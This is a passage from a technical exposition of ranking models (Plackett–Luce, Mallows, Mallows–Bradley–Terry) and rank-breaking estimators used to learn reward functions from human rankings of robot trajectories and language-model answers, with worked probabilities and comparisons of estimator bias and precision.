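Han and Xu call the general property internal consistency. For any ordering of a subset of trajectories, the probabilities of all rankings of the full set that preserve that ordering add up to its Plackett–Luce probability for the subset alone. So if raters are equally reliable in both tasks, utilities estimated from pairs and from sets of ten are on the same scale, and a researcher can combine both kinds of data in one likelihood.

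Some extensions of Bradley–Terry lack this property. In Mallows' 1957 model, before he simplified it, the rater compares every pair independently and starts again if the answers form a cycle. With A, B and C, the answers are consistent with probability 37/45. Among the consistent results, A is above B with probability 26/37, or about 0.70, instead of 2/3. Discarding the cycles changes the pairwise marginal, so the strengths no longer give the odds a researcher would observe in the finished rankings.

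Despite the exact match in Plackett–Luce, a ranking is not equivalent to a set of independent comparisons, because independent comparisons of A, B and C can form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. A statistician who splits rankings into pairs therefore has to consider both bias and lost precision.

### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the rest of the set. *Independence of alternatives in ranking models* (Lambrecht, 2020) notes that the two conditions are equivalent when every option has some chance of being chosen. In the robot example, A is twice as likely as B to come first, and adding or removing C and D does not change that ratio.

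The assumption is hard to accept when some trajectories are nearly identical. Suppose the robot can go through the left corridor or the right one, and raters think the two routes are equally good, so each gets half of the first places. If we add a second recording of the left route that differs only in a trivial detail, all three recordings have the same strength. Plackett–Luce then gives each recording a third of the first places, and the left route gets two thirds. In the noise derivation, the better-looking of the two left recordings scores log 2 higher on average than a single recording would, which turns even odds into two to one.

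A sensible rater would probably still choose the right-hand route half the time. Whatever makes her overrate one recording of the left-hand route would make her overrate the other, so her errors on the two would be almost the same, whereas Plackett–Luce assumes errors are independent. The problem does not arise in Yellott's drinks example, because every drink has the same number of copies.

If raters behave this way, the fitted utilities will be wrong, and the direction of the error depends on what the researcher collects. Suppose half the raters put the right route first, and the other half put it last, behind both left recordings. They order the two left recordings at random.

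- If the researcher records only first places, the right route gets 1/2 and each left recording gets 1/4. The fitted strength of the right route is twice that of each left recording, a utility gap of 0.69.
- If the researcher uses the full rankings, the right route's fitted strength is only 0.78 times that of each left recording. After one left recording comes first, the other always beats the right route at the second stage, and the model interprets this as evidence against the right route.

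The raters are indifferent between the routes in both cases. With pairwise comparisons, every pair would split evenly, so Bradley–Terry would correctly fit equal utilities. This problem matters for reward learning because an agent that has partly learned a task may produce many almost identical runs. Choosing varied trajectories for each set reduces the problem without changing the model.

### Ranking best first or worst first

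So far, the rater has always picked the best remaining trajectory. She could also build the same ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly removing the worst. The natural version of the model then inverts the strengths. A, B, C and D have probabilities of removal proportional to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so D goes first with probability 8/15. The pairwise marginals stay the same, and A still finishes above B with probability 2/3. But the probabilities of complete rankings can change:

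| Order | Difference from ABCD | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | None | 64/315 (0.203) | 64/315 (0.203) |
| BACD | Top two swapped | 64/495 (0.129) | 32/315 (0.102) |
| ACBD | Middle two swapped | 64/525 (0.122) | 64/525 (0.122) |
| ABDC | Bottom two swapped | 32/315 (0.102) | 64/495 (0.129) |

When the rater works from the top, swapping A and B is a more probable mistake than swapping C and D, even though A's strength is twice B's and C's is twice D's. Swapping C and D halves the probability of the ranking because they are the only two options in the final choice. Swapping A and B multiplies it by 7/11 because C and D are also available when the rater picks the first two. When the rater works from the bottom, swapping A and B halves the probability and swapping C and D multiplies it by 7/11.

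Luce proved in 1959 that the two procedures give the same probability to every ranking only if all the strengths are equal. Marden gives a short proof with three trajectories. The pairwise probabilities have to agree, which forces the worst-first strengths to be the inverses of the best-first ones. Setting the two probabilities of ABC equal then requires B's utility to be exactly halfway between A's and C's. Doing the same for ACB requires C's utility to be halfway between A's and B's. Both conditions can hold only if all three utilities are equal. (The probabilities of ABCD agree in the table because the four utilities are evenly spaced.)

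According to Lambrecht, Gérard Debreu raised this inconsistency as an objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. The inconsistency is a problem because each assumption looks harmless. If someone ranks three tones by loudness, it should not matter whether she starts with the loudest or the softest.

Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, traces the conflict to the shape of the noise. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the high side, so a trajectory occasionally looks far better than it is but rarely looks far worse. Picking the worst first under the same axiom requires noise with a longer tail on the low side. If the noise is symmetric, as in Thurstone's normal model, and the rater sorts a single set of impressions, it makes no difference whether the rater picks the best or the worst first.

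Yellott also searched by computer for the largest possible disagreement with three options, and found that the two probabilities of a ranking never differed by more than 0.05. He considered a difference that small practically impossible to detect in an experiment, but whether it can be detected depends on the amount of data. In 5,000 rankings of the robot's four runs, raters working from the top would be expected to produce the order BACD about 646 times, and raters working from the bottom about 508 times. The gap is about six times the standard error of either count, so a large data set could reveal it if the rest of the model were correct.

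Even a small difference in probabilities can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, one rater gave ABC and the other gave CBA. The best-first model puts B's utility 0.35 above that of A and C, while the worst-first model, fitted to the same rankings, puts it 0.35 below. Both raters ranked B second, so B wins both second-stage choices when the model works from the top and is removed in both when it works from the bottom. The pairwise comparisons contain no evidence that B is better or worse than the others, so the assumed direction alone determines B's position.

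A researcher who plans to use Plackett–Luce should therefore decide before collecting rankings whether raters will work from the best clip down or the worst clip up. The interface can enforce best-first ranking by asking for the best clip, removing it from the screen and asking again. If some raters work from the bottom, their rankings need the worst-first likelihood. Many interfaces let people drag clips into order however they like, so the researcher doesn't know what sequence of choices produced the ranking. Marden thinks people probably mix strategies, for example by rejecting the worst item, sorting the others into groups and then comparing pairs within each group.

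When researchers don't know whether raters picked the best or the worst trajectory first, they can fit the model both ways. The worst-first fit needs no new software, because they can reverse every ranking, fit the ordinary model and change the sign of the utilities. If the two fits order a pair of trajectories differently, the rankings do not establish which one is better without an assumption about how the raters worked.

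## Mallows: a ranking as a reference order with errors

The Mallows model replaces the strengths with a reference ranking, and an observed ranking becomes less probable with every pair it puts the wrong way round:

P(π) = φ^d(π, π₀) / Z(φ)

Here π is the observed ranking, π₀ is the reference ranking, and d is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that the two put in opposite orders. The dispersion φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every rater returns the reference ranking, and at φ = 1 all orders are equally probable. (Some authors define the parameter the other way up. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use an accuracy parameter that equals −log φ, so a larger value means fewer errors.)

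Suppose the reference ranking is ABCD and φ is 1/2. The order BACD misorders one pair, so it is half as probable as ABCD. The order DCBA misorders all six pairs, so it is 1/64 as probable.

Z(φ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In general, finding it means adding one term for every possible ranking, but with the Kendall distance the sum splits into factors:

Z(φ) = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

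where m is the number of trajectories. For four trajectories and φ = 1/2, this is 3/2 × 7/4 × 15/8 = 315/64, so ABCD has a probability of 64/315.

The Mallows model can also use other distances. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) lists three with tractable exact normalizing constants (Kendall, Cayley and Hamming) and three that suit preference data best (Kendall, Spearman and the footrule). Only Kendall is on both lists.

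### Coins and insertions

Mallows derived this formula by simplifying his 1957 model, in which a rater compares every pair independently and starts again if the answers form a cycle. In the simpler version, each answer agrees with the reference ranking with the same probability p.

For four trajectories, the probability that the six coins produce a given ranking with d misordered pairs is p^(6−d) × (1 − p)^d, which equals p⁶ × ((1 − p)/p)^d. Because p⁶ is the same for every ranking, dropping it leaves the Mallows formula with φ = (1 − p)/p. If each coin is right two times in three, φ = 1/2.

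This is a plausible account of how people rank only for short lists. At p = 2/3, the six pairwise answers for four trajectories are free of cycles 43% of the time. With ten trajectories, the rater would give answers free of cycles only about once in 280,000 attempts.

Discarding cycles again changes the pairwise marginals, as Marden warns. The coin for A and D puts A first with probability 2/3, but A finishes above D in 84% of the rankings that remain. If D finishes above A, then B must be in the wrong order with at least one of them, and so must C. Every such ranking misorders at least three pairs, and the rule against cycles discards most of the attempts in which D beat A.

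Repeated insertion produces the same distribution without discarding anything. It takes the trajectories in reference order and places each one in a growing list. The new trajectory usually goes to the bottom, where it belongs, and each place further up is φ times as probable as the one below:

| Inserted trajectory | Bottom | One place up | Two places up | Three places up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
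| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | | |
| C | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | |
| D | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

Each place the new trajectory moves up puts it ahead of one that should precede it, which adds one misordered pair. Multiplying the probabilities for the three insertions therefore gives φ^d divided by the three factors of Z(φ). *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) describes insertion as the standard way to draw samples from the model.

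### Bradley–Terry probabilities for the coins

The coins don't all need the same bias. In the 1957 model they follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it is now called the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model. Every ranking of the same trajectories involves the same pairs, so the denominators sᵢ + sⱼ cancel. A trajectory in first place has won m − 1 comparisons, the one in second place has won m − 2, and so on, which gives

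P(π) ∝ s_π(1)^(m−1) × s_π(2)^(m−2) × … × s_π(m−1)

With strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the order ABCD has a probability of 0.285, compared with 0.203 under Plackett–Luce, which discards nothing.

The ordinary Mallows model and the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model are thus two special cases of one procedure. Marden points out that when the strengths fall by a constant factor, as they do from A to D, the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model becomes a different one-parameter model, also due to Mallows. This model replaces the Kendall distance with Spearman's, the sum of squared differences in position.

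The Mallows–Bradley–Terry model keeps the strengths, so it can estimate how far apart the trajectories are, but its normalizing constant has no convenient closed form. *Combining MM-Algorithms and MCMC Procedures for Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Mallows-Bradley-Terry Models* (Sawadogo, Lafon and Dossou-Gbété, 2019) avoids computing the constant by simulating rankings at each step of the fit. The paper applies the method to 32 consumers' rankings of four salad dressings by tartness. The fitted strengths were 0.058, 0.721, 0.156 and 0.064, so the model gives the second dressing odds of 4.6 to 1 over the third in a single comparison.

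The fit depends only on each trajectory's average position. If one rater ranks three trajectories ABC and another ranks them CBA, all three average second place, so they get equal strengths, which they would not under Plackett–Luce.

### The same four runs under Mallows and Plackett–Luce

Each of the robot's runs has half the strength of the one before, which makes φ = 1/2 the natural value for comparing ordinary Mallows with Plackett–Luce:

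| Order | Misordered pairs | Mallows | Plackett–Luce, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 64/315 (0.203) | 64/315 (0.203) |
| BACD | 1 | 32/315 (0.102) | 64/495 (0.129) |
| ACBD | 1 | 32/315 (0.102) | 64/525 (0.122) |
| ABDC | 1 | 32/315 (0.102) | 32/315 (0.102) |
| DCBA | 6 | 1/315 (0.003) | 1/315 (0.003) |

Mallows and Plackett–Luce agree on the reference ranking and its reverse, but not on the orders that differ from the reference by a single swap. Mallows, unlike Plackett–Luce, gives these orders the same probability wherever the swap occurs in the list.

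Marden, following Fligner and Verducci, describes Mallows as a series of choices like those in Plackett–Luce, in which the rater picks the best trajectory, then the best of the rest. The two models give A, B, C and D the same probabilities of first place, 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, but can differ on second place. Suppose the rater picks B first. Plackett–Luce then gives A a probability of 8/11 for second place, because A has 8 of the remaining 11 units of strength. Mallows gives A only 4/7, the probability it assigns to the best of any three remaining trajectories.

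So Mallows violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A is four times as likely as C to come first, but once B has been ranked first, A is only twice as likely as C to come second.

The pairwise marginals differ too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, a method for training language models, give the Mallows marginal for two items that are s positions apart in the reference ranking:

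(s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

| Pairs | Positions apart | Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A–C, B–D | 2 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| A–D | 3 | 0.838 | 0.889 |

Under Mallows, A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, but A's odds against C are only 3.2 to 1. Log-odds therefore don't add along a chain, so no set of Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce all six marginals.

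Under Mallows, the probability that one item beats another also depends on which other items are ranked. If raters rank only A, C and D, and a researcher applies Mallows to those three with φ = 1/2, A and C become neighbours in the reference order, and A beats C with probability 0.667 instead of 0.762. Plackett–Luce gives 0.8 with or without B. A researcher who combines rankings of different subsets under Mallows must therefore decide whether to treat each one as a complete ranking or as part of a longer ranking that the rater never reported.

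Mallows makes a weaker assumption than Plackett–Luce in one respect. It gives the same result whether the researcher counts from the best or the worst, because reversing both the observed ranking and the reference ranking leaves the Kendall distance unchanged. For the raters who gave ABC and CBA, any reference ranking disagrees with their two rankings on three pairs in total, so the best-fitting φ is 1, which makes every order equally likely.

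### Finding the reference ranking

For n observed rankings, the log-likelihood is

(total number of misordered pairs) × log φ − n × log Z(φ)

Since log φ is negative and Z(φ) does not depend on the reference ranking, the maximum likelihood reference ranking for any φ is the one with the fewest misordered pairs in total. Social choice theorists call this the Kemeny ranking. Given that ranking, the maximum likelihood value of φ makes the expected number of misordered pairs per ranking equal to the observed average. For four trajectories, φ = 1/2 corresponds to an average of 1.64 misordered pairs, and an average of 1 gives a φ of about 0.31.

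The second step is a search over one number, but the first can be very slow. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For short lists, a computer can try every order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for 15,000 rankings of five language models, which have 120 possible orders, and then searched for φ. The reference ranking never changed in 1,000 refits to resampled data, but with so many rankings even a small lead can be stable.

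The best order need not be unique. If three raters give ABC, BCA and CAB, each of those orders disagrees with the raters' rankings on four pairs in total and every other order disagrees on five, so the three tie for the highest likelihood.

### What one dispersion parameter leaves out

A value of φ estimated from lists of four should not be reused for lists of ten. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, show that if φ stays fixed while the list grows, the sampled rankings become more and more similar to the reference ranking, measured by the share of pairs they misorder. Their formula for the expected distance gives these values at φ = 1/2:

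| Trajectories | Expected misordered pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 16% |
| 100 | 97 | 2% |

The number of misordered pairs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. This is because repeated insertion lengthens the list by adding trajectories worse than all those already in it, and most of the new pairs are so far apart in the reference ranking that raters rarely reverse them.

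When an engineer records six more runs of the same robot, the new trajectories are more likely to fall among the old ones, giving the existing runs closer competitors. In earlier work with other colleagues, Boehmer and Faliszewski proposed a normalized model that fixes the expected share of misordered pairs and calculates φ from it. To keep that share at 27% when the list grows from four trajectories to ten, φ has to rise from 0.50 to about 0.69. Boehmer and colleagues find that the real rankings they examined behave more like the normalized version. They also warn against the common practice of testing algorithms on values of φ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which produces mostly near-unanimous rankings when the lists are long.

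A single φ also applies the same dispersion to every part of the list, though raters may take great care over the best run and little over the last two. The generalized Mallows model of Fligner and Verducci accounts for this by giving each stage of the ranking its own dispersion. If φ is 1/4 when the rater picks the best of four and 1/2 afterwards, BACD is a quarter as probable as ABCD, while ACBD and ABDC are still half as probable. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) also argues against a uniform penalty for errors, and estimates the distance, the reference ranking and the dispersion together.

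For four trajectories, the generalized model has three dispersion parameters, as many as Plackett–Luce has free strengths. But these parameters describe how carefully raters choose at each stage and don't measure how much better A is than B.

### An order and an error rate, but no utility gaps

Suppose raters can hardly tell A from B, but almost all agree that both are much better than C. Plackett–Luce would fit a small utility gap between A and B and a large one between B and C. A Mallows model with the reference ranking ABCD must give A over B and B over C the same probability, 1/(1 + φ), so it averages the hard comparison with the easy one. The fitted order may be correct, but φ alone can't show that the two gaps differ in size.

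A low φ can mean that the raters are careful or that the runs differ greatly in quality. The scale in Bradley–Terry is ambiguous in the same way, but Bradley–Terry, unlike Mallows, recovers the relative sizes of the gaps in quality between runs.

Anyone who needs utilities alongside a Mallows model has to get them from elsewhere. Spacing the trajectories −log φ apart in the fitted order does produce numbers, and at φ = 1/2 they are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the same as the utilities in the robot example. But the equal spacing comes from the model, so the calculation would give it for any four trajectories. Song and colleagues, who study people choosing from a shortlist that an algorithm has drawn up, use Mallows for the errors and specify separately how much each person values their best item, second-best item and so on.

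An order is enough if the operator only wants to install the best of four control programs, because she only needs to know which run comes first. It isn't enough if she has to choose between a program that always produces B and one that produces A half the time and D the other half. With the robot's utilities, B is worth 1.39 and the gamble averages 1.04, but a larger gap between A and B would reverse the choice without changing the order. An agent in training constantly faces choices like this because it maximizes average reward.

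### A reward function as the source of the order

A researcher can combine Mallows with a reward function by using the function's scores to set the reference ranking. Maximizing the likelihood then means finding the reward function that misorders the fewest pairs in the raters' rankings. Functions that put the ranked trajectories in the same order fit equally well, however much their scores differ.

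For the delivery robot, the weights −0.69 per minute and −1.39 per close pass produce the order ABCD, as do any negative weights that penalize a close pass more heavily than a minute. Weights of −1 and −1.01 fit as well as weights of −1 and −1,000, but the first pair ranks run E (four minutes, no close pass) below C, and the second ranks it above C.

Ranking more varied runs narrows the choice of weights. If the reference ranking put E above C, the penalty for a close pass would have to be larger than the penalty for two minutes. Enough comparisons of this kind could determine the ratio between the weights quite closely, so an ordinal model can still recover the trade-offs in a simple reward function. However, multiplying both weights by ten or applying any increasing function to the total score would not change the fit.

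The number of misordered pairs is also hard to minimize by gradient descent. It changes only when two trajectories swap places, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect on it and the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth function.

One choice is the logistic loss. For each pair in a ranking, it replaces the count of 0 or 1 with

log(1 + exp(loser's score − winner's score))

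This equals −log σ(winner's score − loser's score), which is the Bradley–Terry loss. The smoothed Mallows fit is therefore a Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairs in the rankings, so the size of the utility gaps matters again. In the earlier example, six of the nine raters preferred B to C. The plain count of disagreements is three for every function that scores B above C, but the logistic loss is smallest when the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. That specific gap comes from the logistic curve, not from the Mallows model.

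*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), a study of language models trained on ranked answers, smooths the count with the sigmoid σ(loser's score − winner's score) instead. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so it stays closer to the original count. For the nine raters, the total is 6 − 3σ(gap), which keeps falling as B's lead grows. Even a narrow majority therefore widens the gap without limit unless something else in the training restrains it, so the size of the learned gap is a poor measure of how many raters agreed.

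The two smooth functions also treat apparent mistakes differently. If the preferred trajectory scores 5 less than the other, the logistic loss still has a slope of 0.99 with respect to the difference, while the sigmoid's slope is only 0.007. The sigmoid gives most weight to pairs with similar scores. That limits the harm from a rater who pressed the wrong key, but it also does little to correct a reward function that is badly wrong about a pair.

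### Dispersion in language model training

Chen and colleagues brought Mallows into language model training in 2024 because people agree more about some prompts than others. Nearly everyone accepts the same answer to "1 + 1", but not to a question about the best city in the United States. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, using Bradley–Terry and a reward computed from the model's own probabilities. *MallowsPO* gives each prompt x its own dispersion φ(x).

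One version, based on the Spearman distance, multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by −2 log φ(x). Where people agree, φ(x) is small and the multiplier is large. At φ(x) = 0.61 the multiplier is 1 and the method reduces to DPO. The multiplier acts like the reliability β in Bradley–Terry, but it depends on the prompt instead of the rater. The other version uses the Kendall marginals given above but replaces the difference in position with the difference in reward. This avoids the search for a reference ranking, but rewards are continuous while positions are whole numbers, so the method no longer relies on order alone.

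Chen and colleagues estimate the dispersion from the entropy of the language model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, and not from human disagreement. The estimate tracked the true dispersion in a simulation. Using it for real prompts means assuming that people disagree where the model is uncertain, which may be false when a question has a clear answer that the model hasn't learned.

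The gains over DPO were modest. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Kendall version won 53% to 54% of comparisons on the kind of dialogue it was trained on, and 54% to 61% on two other data sets. With the larger Llama3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 42.6% to 43.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method does better.

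Tang and Feng extended the approach from pairs to choices of the best answer and top-k rankings. They replaced the Kendall distance with the Reverse Major Index, which counts only misordered neighbours in the observed ranking and gives more weight to those near the top. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses the same distance in a Mallows variant of its method for raters with different preferences.

This distance gives a simple formula for the probability of choosing any item from any subset. With two items, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart they are in the reference ranking, so A beats D no more often than it beats B. The distance can also weight errors oddly. If the reference order is ABC, the order BAC has a distance of 2 because its first two runs are the wrong way round, while BCA has a distance of 1 because only its last two are. At φ = 1/2, BCA is therefore twice as probable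 as BAC under the model, although it puts the best run last.

In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Mallows version trained on top-2 rankings had a win rate of 53.0%, against 47.7% for a Plackett–Luce version trained on the same rankings and 40.2% for DPO. After adjustment for answer length, the win rates were 42.0%, 40.1% and 41.2%, so most of the Mallows version's advantage disappeared. Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order makes the method robust to noisy feedback. Their experiment didn't test this with human raters, because another model ranked the training answers.

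## Breaking a ranking into pairs

Rank breaking replaces a ranking with a set of pairwise comparisons and then treats them as independent. The order ABCD contains six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A researcher can feed all six into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = − sum over the six pairs of log σ(winner's utility − loser's utility)

A ranking of K trajectories gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Any software that fits Bradley–Terry can use them, with either a separate utility for each trajectory or a reward function. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI split its labellers' rankings this way to train InstructGPT.

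This loss, which also smooths the Mallows fit, suits rankings that follow Plackett–Luce, because under that model the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one trajectory ranks above another. As the number of rankings grows, the observed win rates approach those predicted by the true utilities, so the estimates converge on those utilities, which makes the estimator consistent.

The loss is still not the Plackett–Luce likelihood. With strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the six pairwise probabilities for ABCD multiply to 0.169, while Plackett–Luce gives that order a probability of 0.203. Over all 24 orders, the products add up to 0.59 rather than 1, because six independent comparisons would contain a cycle 41% of the time.

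### The pairs share one rater's errors

In the noise derivation of Plackett–Luce, the rater adds a single error to A's utility, and the same error affects A's comparisons with B, C and D. If the error makes A look better than it is, she will probably rank it above all three. Plackett–Luce ranks A first with probability 8/15, or 0.53. If the three comparisons were independent, A would win them all with probability 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9, or 0.47.

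The usual standard errors do not account for this dependence, so they are too small. When all K trajectories are equally strong, the reported variance is too small by a factor of (K + 1)/3. The correct standard errors are then 1.29 times the reported ones for rankings of four, and 1.91 times for rankings of ten. The 45 pairs from a ranking of ten therefore carry as much information as about 12 independent comparisons.

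The remedy is to treat the whole ranking as one observation. Zhu and colleagues' variance formula does this by summing the slope of the loss over all the pairs in a ranking, then measuring how much that sum varies from one ranking to the next. A researcher can also resample whole rankings, refit the model each time and see how much the utilities change. If each rater ranked several sets, it is safer to resample raters, because someone who overlooks close passes will do so in every set. Similar care is needed when testing a reward function on held-out data, because A over C is not a fresh test if A over B and B over C are in the training set.

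*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under Plackett–Luce, the results of pairwise comparisons are independent when the pairs have no trajectory in common. One ranking of K trajectories therefore yields K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down), as long as the researcher chooses the pairs before seeing the ranking.

Taken literally, this would let a researcher show a rater ten copies each of A and B in one set and collect ten independent answers to the same question. The paper acknowledges that this benefit may be an artifact of the model, since a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

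### Leaving some pairs out

A ranking of 100 trajectories contains 4,950 pairs, so a researcher may want to keep only some of them. Some selections bias the estimates, and collecting more rankings doesn't remove the bias. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives a condition for avoiding this. Among the rankings in which the researcher keeps the comparison between two items, the odds that one is above the other must equal the ratio of their strengths.

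Suppose raters rank only B, C and D, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and follow Plackett–Luce exactly. The true probability that B finishes above C is 0.667, and both neighbouring utility gaps are 0.69. With unlimited rankings, four ways of choosing pairs give these results:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | B above C, among kept B–C pairs | Fitted gap, B–C | Fitted gap, C–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
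| Winner against each of the rest | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours only | 0.633 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Everyone against last place | 0.732 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

(The fitted gaps come from one Bradley–Terry fit to all the kept pairs. For neighbours, the three pairwise shares are not quite compatible with any set of strengths, so the fit puts B above C with probability 0.624 instead of 0.633.)

When the rater first picks either B or C, the odds are 4 to 2 in favour of B, whether or not D is still available. The kept pairs preserve those odds if the decision to keep the pair doesn't depend on which of the two she picked, but they can be biased if it does.

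Comparing the winner with the rest passes this test. The researcher keeps the B–C pair whenever B or C comes first, whatever happens afterwards.

Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking biases the comparison between B and C. If the rater picks B first, the researcher keeps the pair only if C comes next, which has probability 2/3. If she picks C first, B has to come next, which has probability 4/5. The researcher therefore discards a larger share of B's wins than of C's, and in these rankings B's odds drop from 2 to 1 to about 1.67 to 1. When D comes first, B and C are always neighbours and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Across all rankings, B wins a fraction 0.633 of the kept pairs, compared with the 0.667 that odds of 2 to 1 imply.

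Comparing every item with the last-place item has the opposite effect. After the rater picks B first, the researcher keeps the pair of B and C only if D takes second place, which happens with probability 1/3. After the rater picks C first, D takes second place with probability only 1/5. The researcher therefore keeps a larger share of B's wins than of C's, which exaggerates B's lead.

The general rule is that if a researcher compares the item in some position with any item below it, they must compare it with every item below it and weight those comparisons equally. Khetan and Oh credit this rule to the 2013 paper and another one led by Azari Soufiani. Different positions can have different weights because each position records a separate choice. The rule allows all pairs, all pairs that involve one of the top k items, and all pairs within the bottom k. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove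 that using only adjacent pairs is consistent if and only if every item has the same strength, in which case there are no differences in strength to estimate.

If full rankings produce too many pairs, a researcher can also sample pairs at random. Each pair then has the same chance of selection whichever trajectory won, so sampling doesn't change the odds of one trajectory beating the other.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their selections of pairs with an estimator that solves linear equations built from the pairwise counts, instead of minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. On up to 1,000 simulated Plackett–Luce rankings, using all pairs gave about the same squared error as maximizing the full likelihood with the minorization–maximization algorithm, and using only neighbouring pairs gave a larger error. Their method was also much faster. Each iteration of minorization–maximization takes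 time that grows with the cube of the list length, while counting all pairs takes time that grows with its square.

For the sushi rankings, the target was the full-likelihood fit to all 5,000 customers. The neighbours-only estimates did not converge to it. The all-pairs estimates came closer but were still worse than the full-likelihood estimates. The paper attributes this to Plackett–Luce fitting the sushi data poorly.

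### What all pairs can tolerate

The rule above assumes that raters pick the best remaining trajectory at each stage. If they remove the worst one instead, comparing the last-placed trajectory with the rest becomes consistent, and comparing the winner with the rest becomes biased. Using all pairs is consistent in both cases, because the pairwise marginals are the same whether raters work from the top or the bottom.

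Using all pairs also handles the near-duplicate example better than Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce, when fitted to the full rankings, gives the right-hand route a lower utility than both left-hand recordings, although the raters are indifferent between the routes. Breaking the same rankings into all their pairs gives the three recordings equal utilities.

All-pairs estimation therefore assumes less than Plackett–Luce estimation, because it only requires each pairwise marginal to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The probabilities of complete rankings can take other forms. If the marginals don't follow that formula, as when the rankings come from a Mallows model, neither method recovers the true utilities.

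### Counting each choice once

Weighting all six pairs from the ranking ABCD equally counts the choice of A three times, the choice of B twice and the choice of C once. This doesn't bias the estimates, but it gives the early choices too much influence. A's three wins come from one decision, so they contain less information than three separate comparisons.

Khetan and Oh correct for this by weighting each comparison by 1/(κ − p), where κ is the length of the list and p is the position of the winner. In ABCD, A's three comparisons get a weight of 1/3 each, B's two get 1/2 each and C's one gets 1, so every choice has a total weight of 1.

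They also extend the method to rankings with gaps. Suppose a rater says that A is the best run and D the worst, but doesn't order B and C. Her answer implies five pairs, but using them all introduces the bias described above, because B over D and C over D are comparisons with last place, without the B–C comparison that would balance them.

Khetan and Oh use only comparisons won by a separator, which is an item that has at least one item below it and whose order relative to every other item is known. Here A is a separator because it is above the other three. B and C are not separators because their order relative to each other is unknown, and D is not one because it has nothing below it. The method keeps A over B, A over C and A over D, and discards B over D and C over D. In their example with six items, it keeps six of the 13 known pairs.

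Their simulations used 1,024 items with utilities drawn evenly between −2 and 2, and each simulated rater saw 128 of them. When raters ranked only their favourites, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs were less accurate. In another test, where the rankings had eight separators in random positions, the weighted method's error fell in inverse proportion to the number of rankings, as expected. Drawing the same number of known pairs at random gave an inconsistent estimator, although this approach can have a smaller error when data are scarce.

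Weights matter most when the sets differ in size. In one simulation, 1,024 raters each ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and 81,920 others each chose between two. Equal weights gave about ten times the squared error of the recommended weights. Each top-eight ranking produces 988 pairs, so the first group contributes about a million pairs and outweighs the second group's 81,920. An operator who combines long rankings of robot runs with single comparisons would face the same problem.

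### Precision compared with the full likelihood

Zhu and colleagues prove that estimates from the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and from the equal-weight all-pairs loss both converge to the true weights of a linear reward function. They also show that the full-likelihood estimates have lower variance when there are many rankings. Their proof is for single actions, but it also applies to trajectories if the return replaces the reward for one action.

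They don't translate the difference into a number of extra rankings, but for free utilities and equally strong trajectories the calculation is short. Let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Apart from a common factor, the variances per ranking are

- (K − 1)/(K − H) for the full likelihood
- 4(K + 1)/(3K) for all pairs with equal weights
- 1 + (H − 1/K)/(K − 1) for all pairs with weights of 1/(κ − p).

The ratios show how many more rankings each pairwise method needs to match the precision of the full likelihood:

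| Trajectories in each ranking | Equal weights | Weights of 1/(κ − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% more | 3% more |
| 10 | 15% more | 3% more |
| 100 | 29% more | 1% more |

With equal weights, the loss of precision approaches a third as the lists get longer. The loss is small for rankings of four items, and a researcher might accept it to get an estimate that doesn't depend on whether raters worked from the top or the bottom. Weighting the pairs recovers most of the lost precision but restores the dependence on direction, because the weights are based on positions counted from the top.

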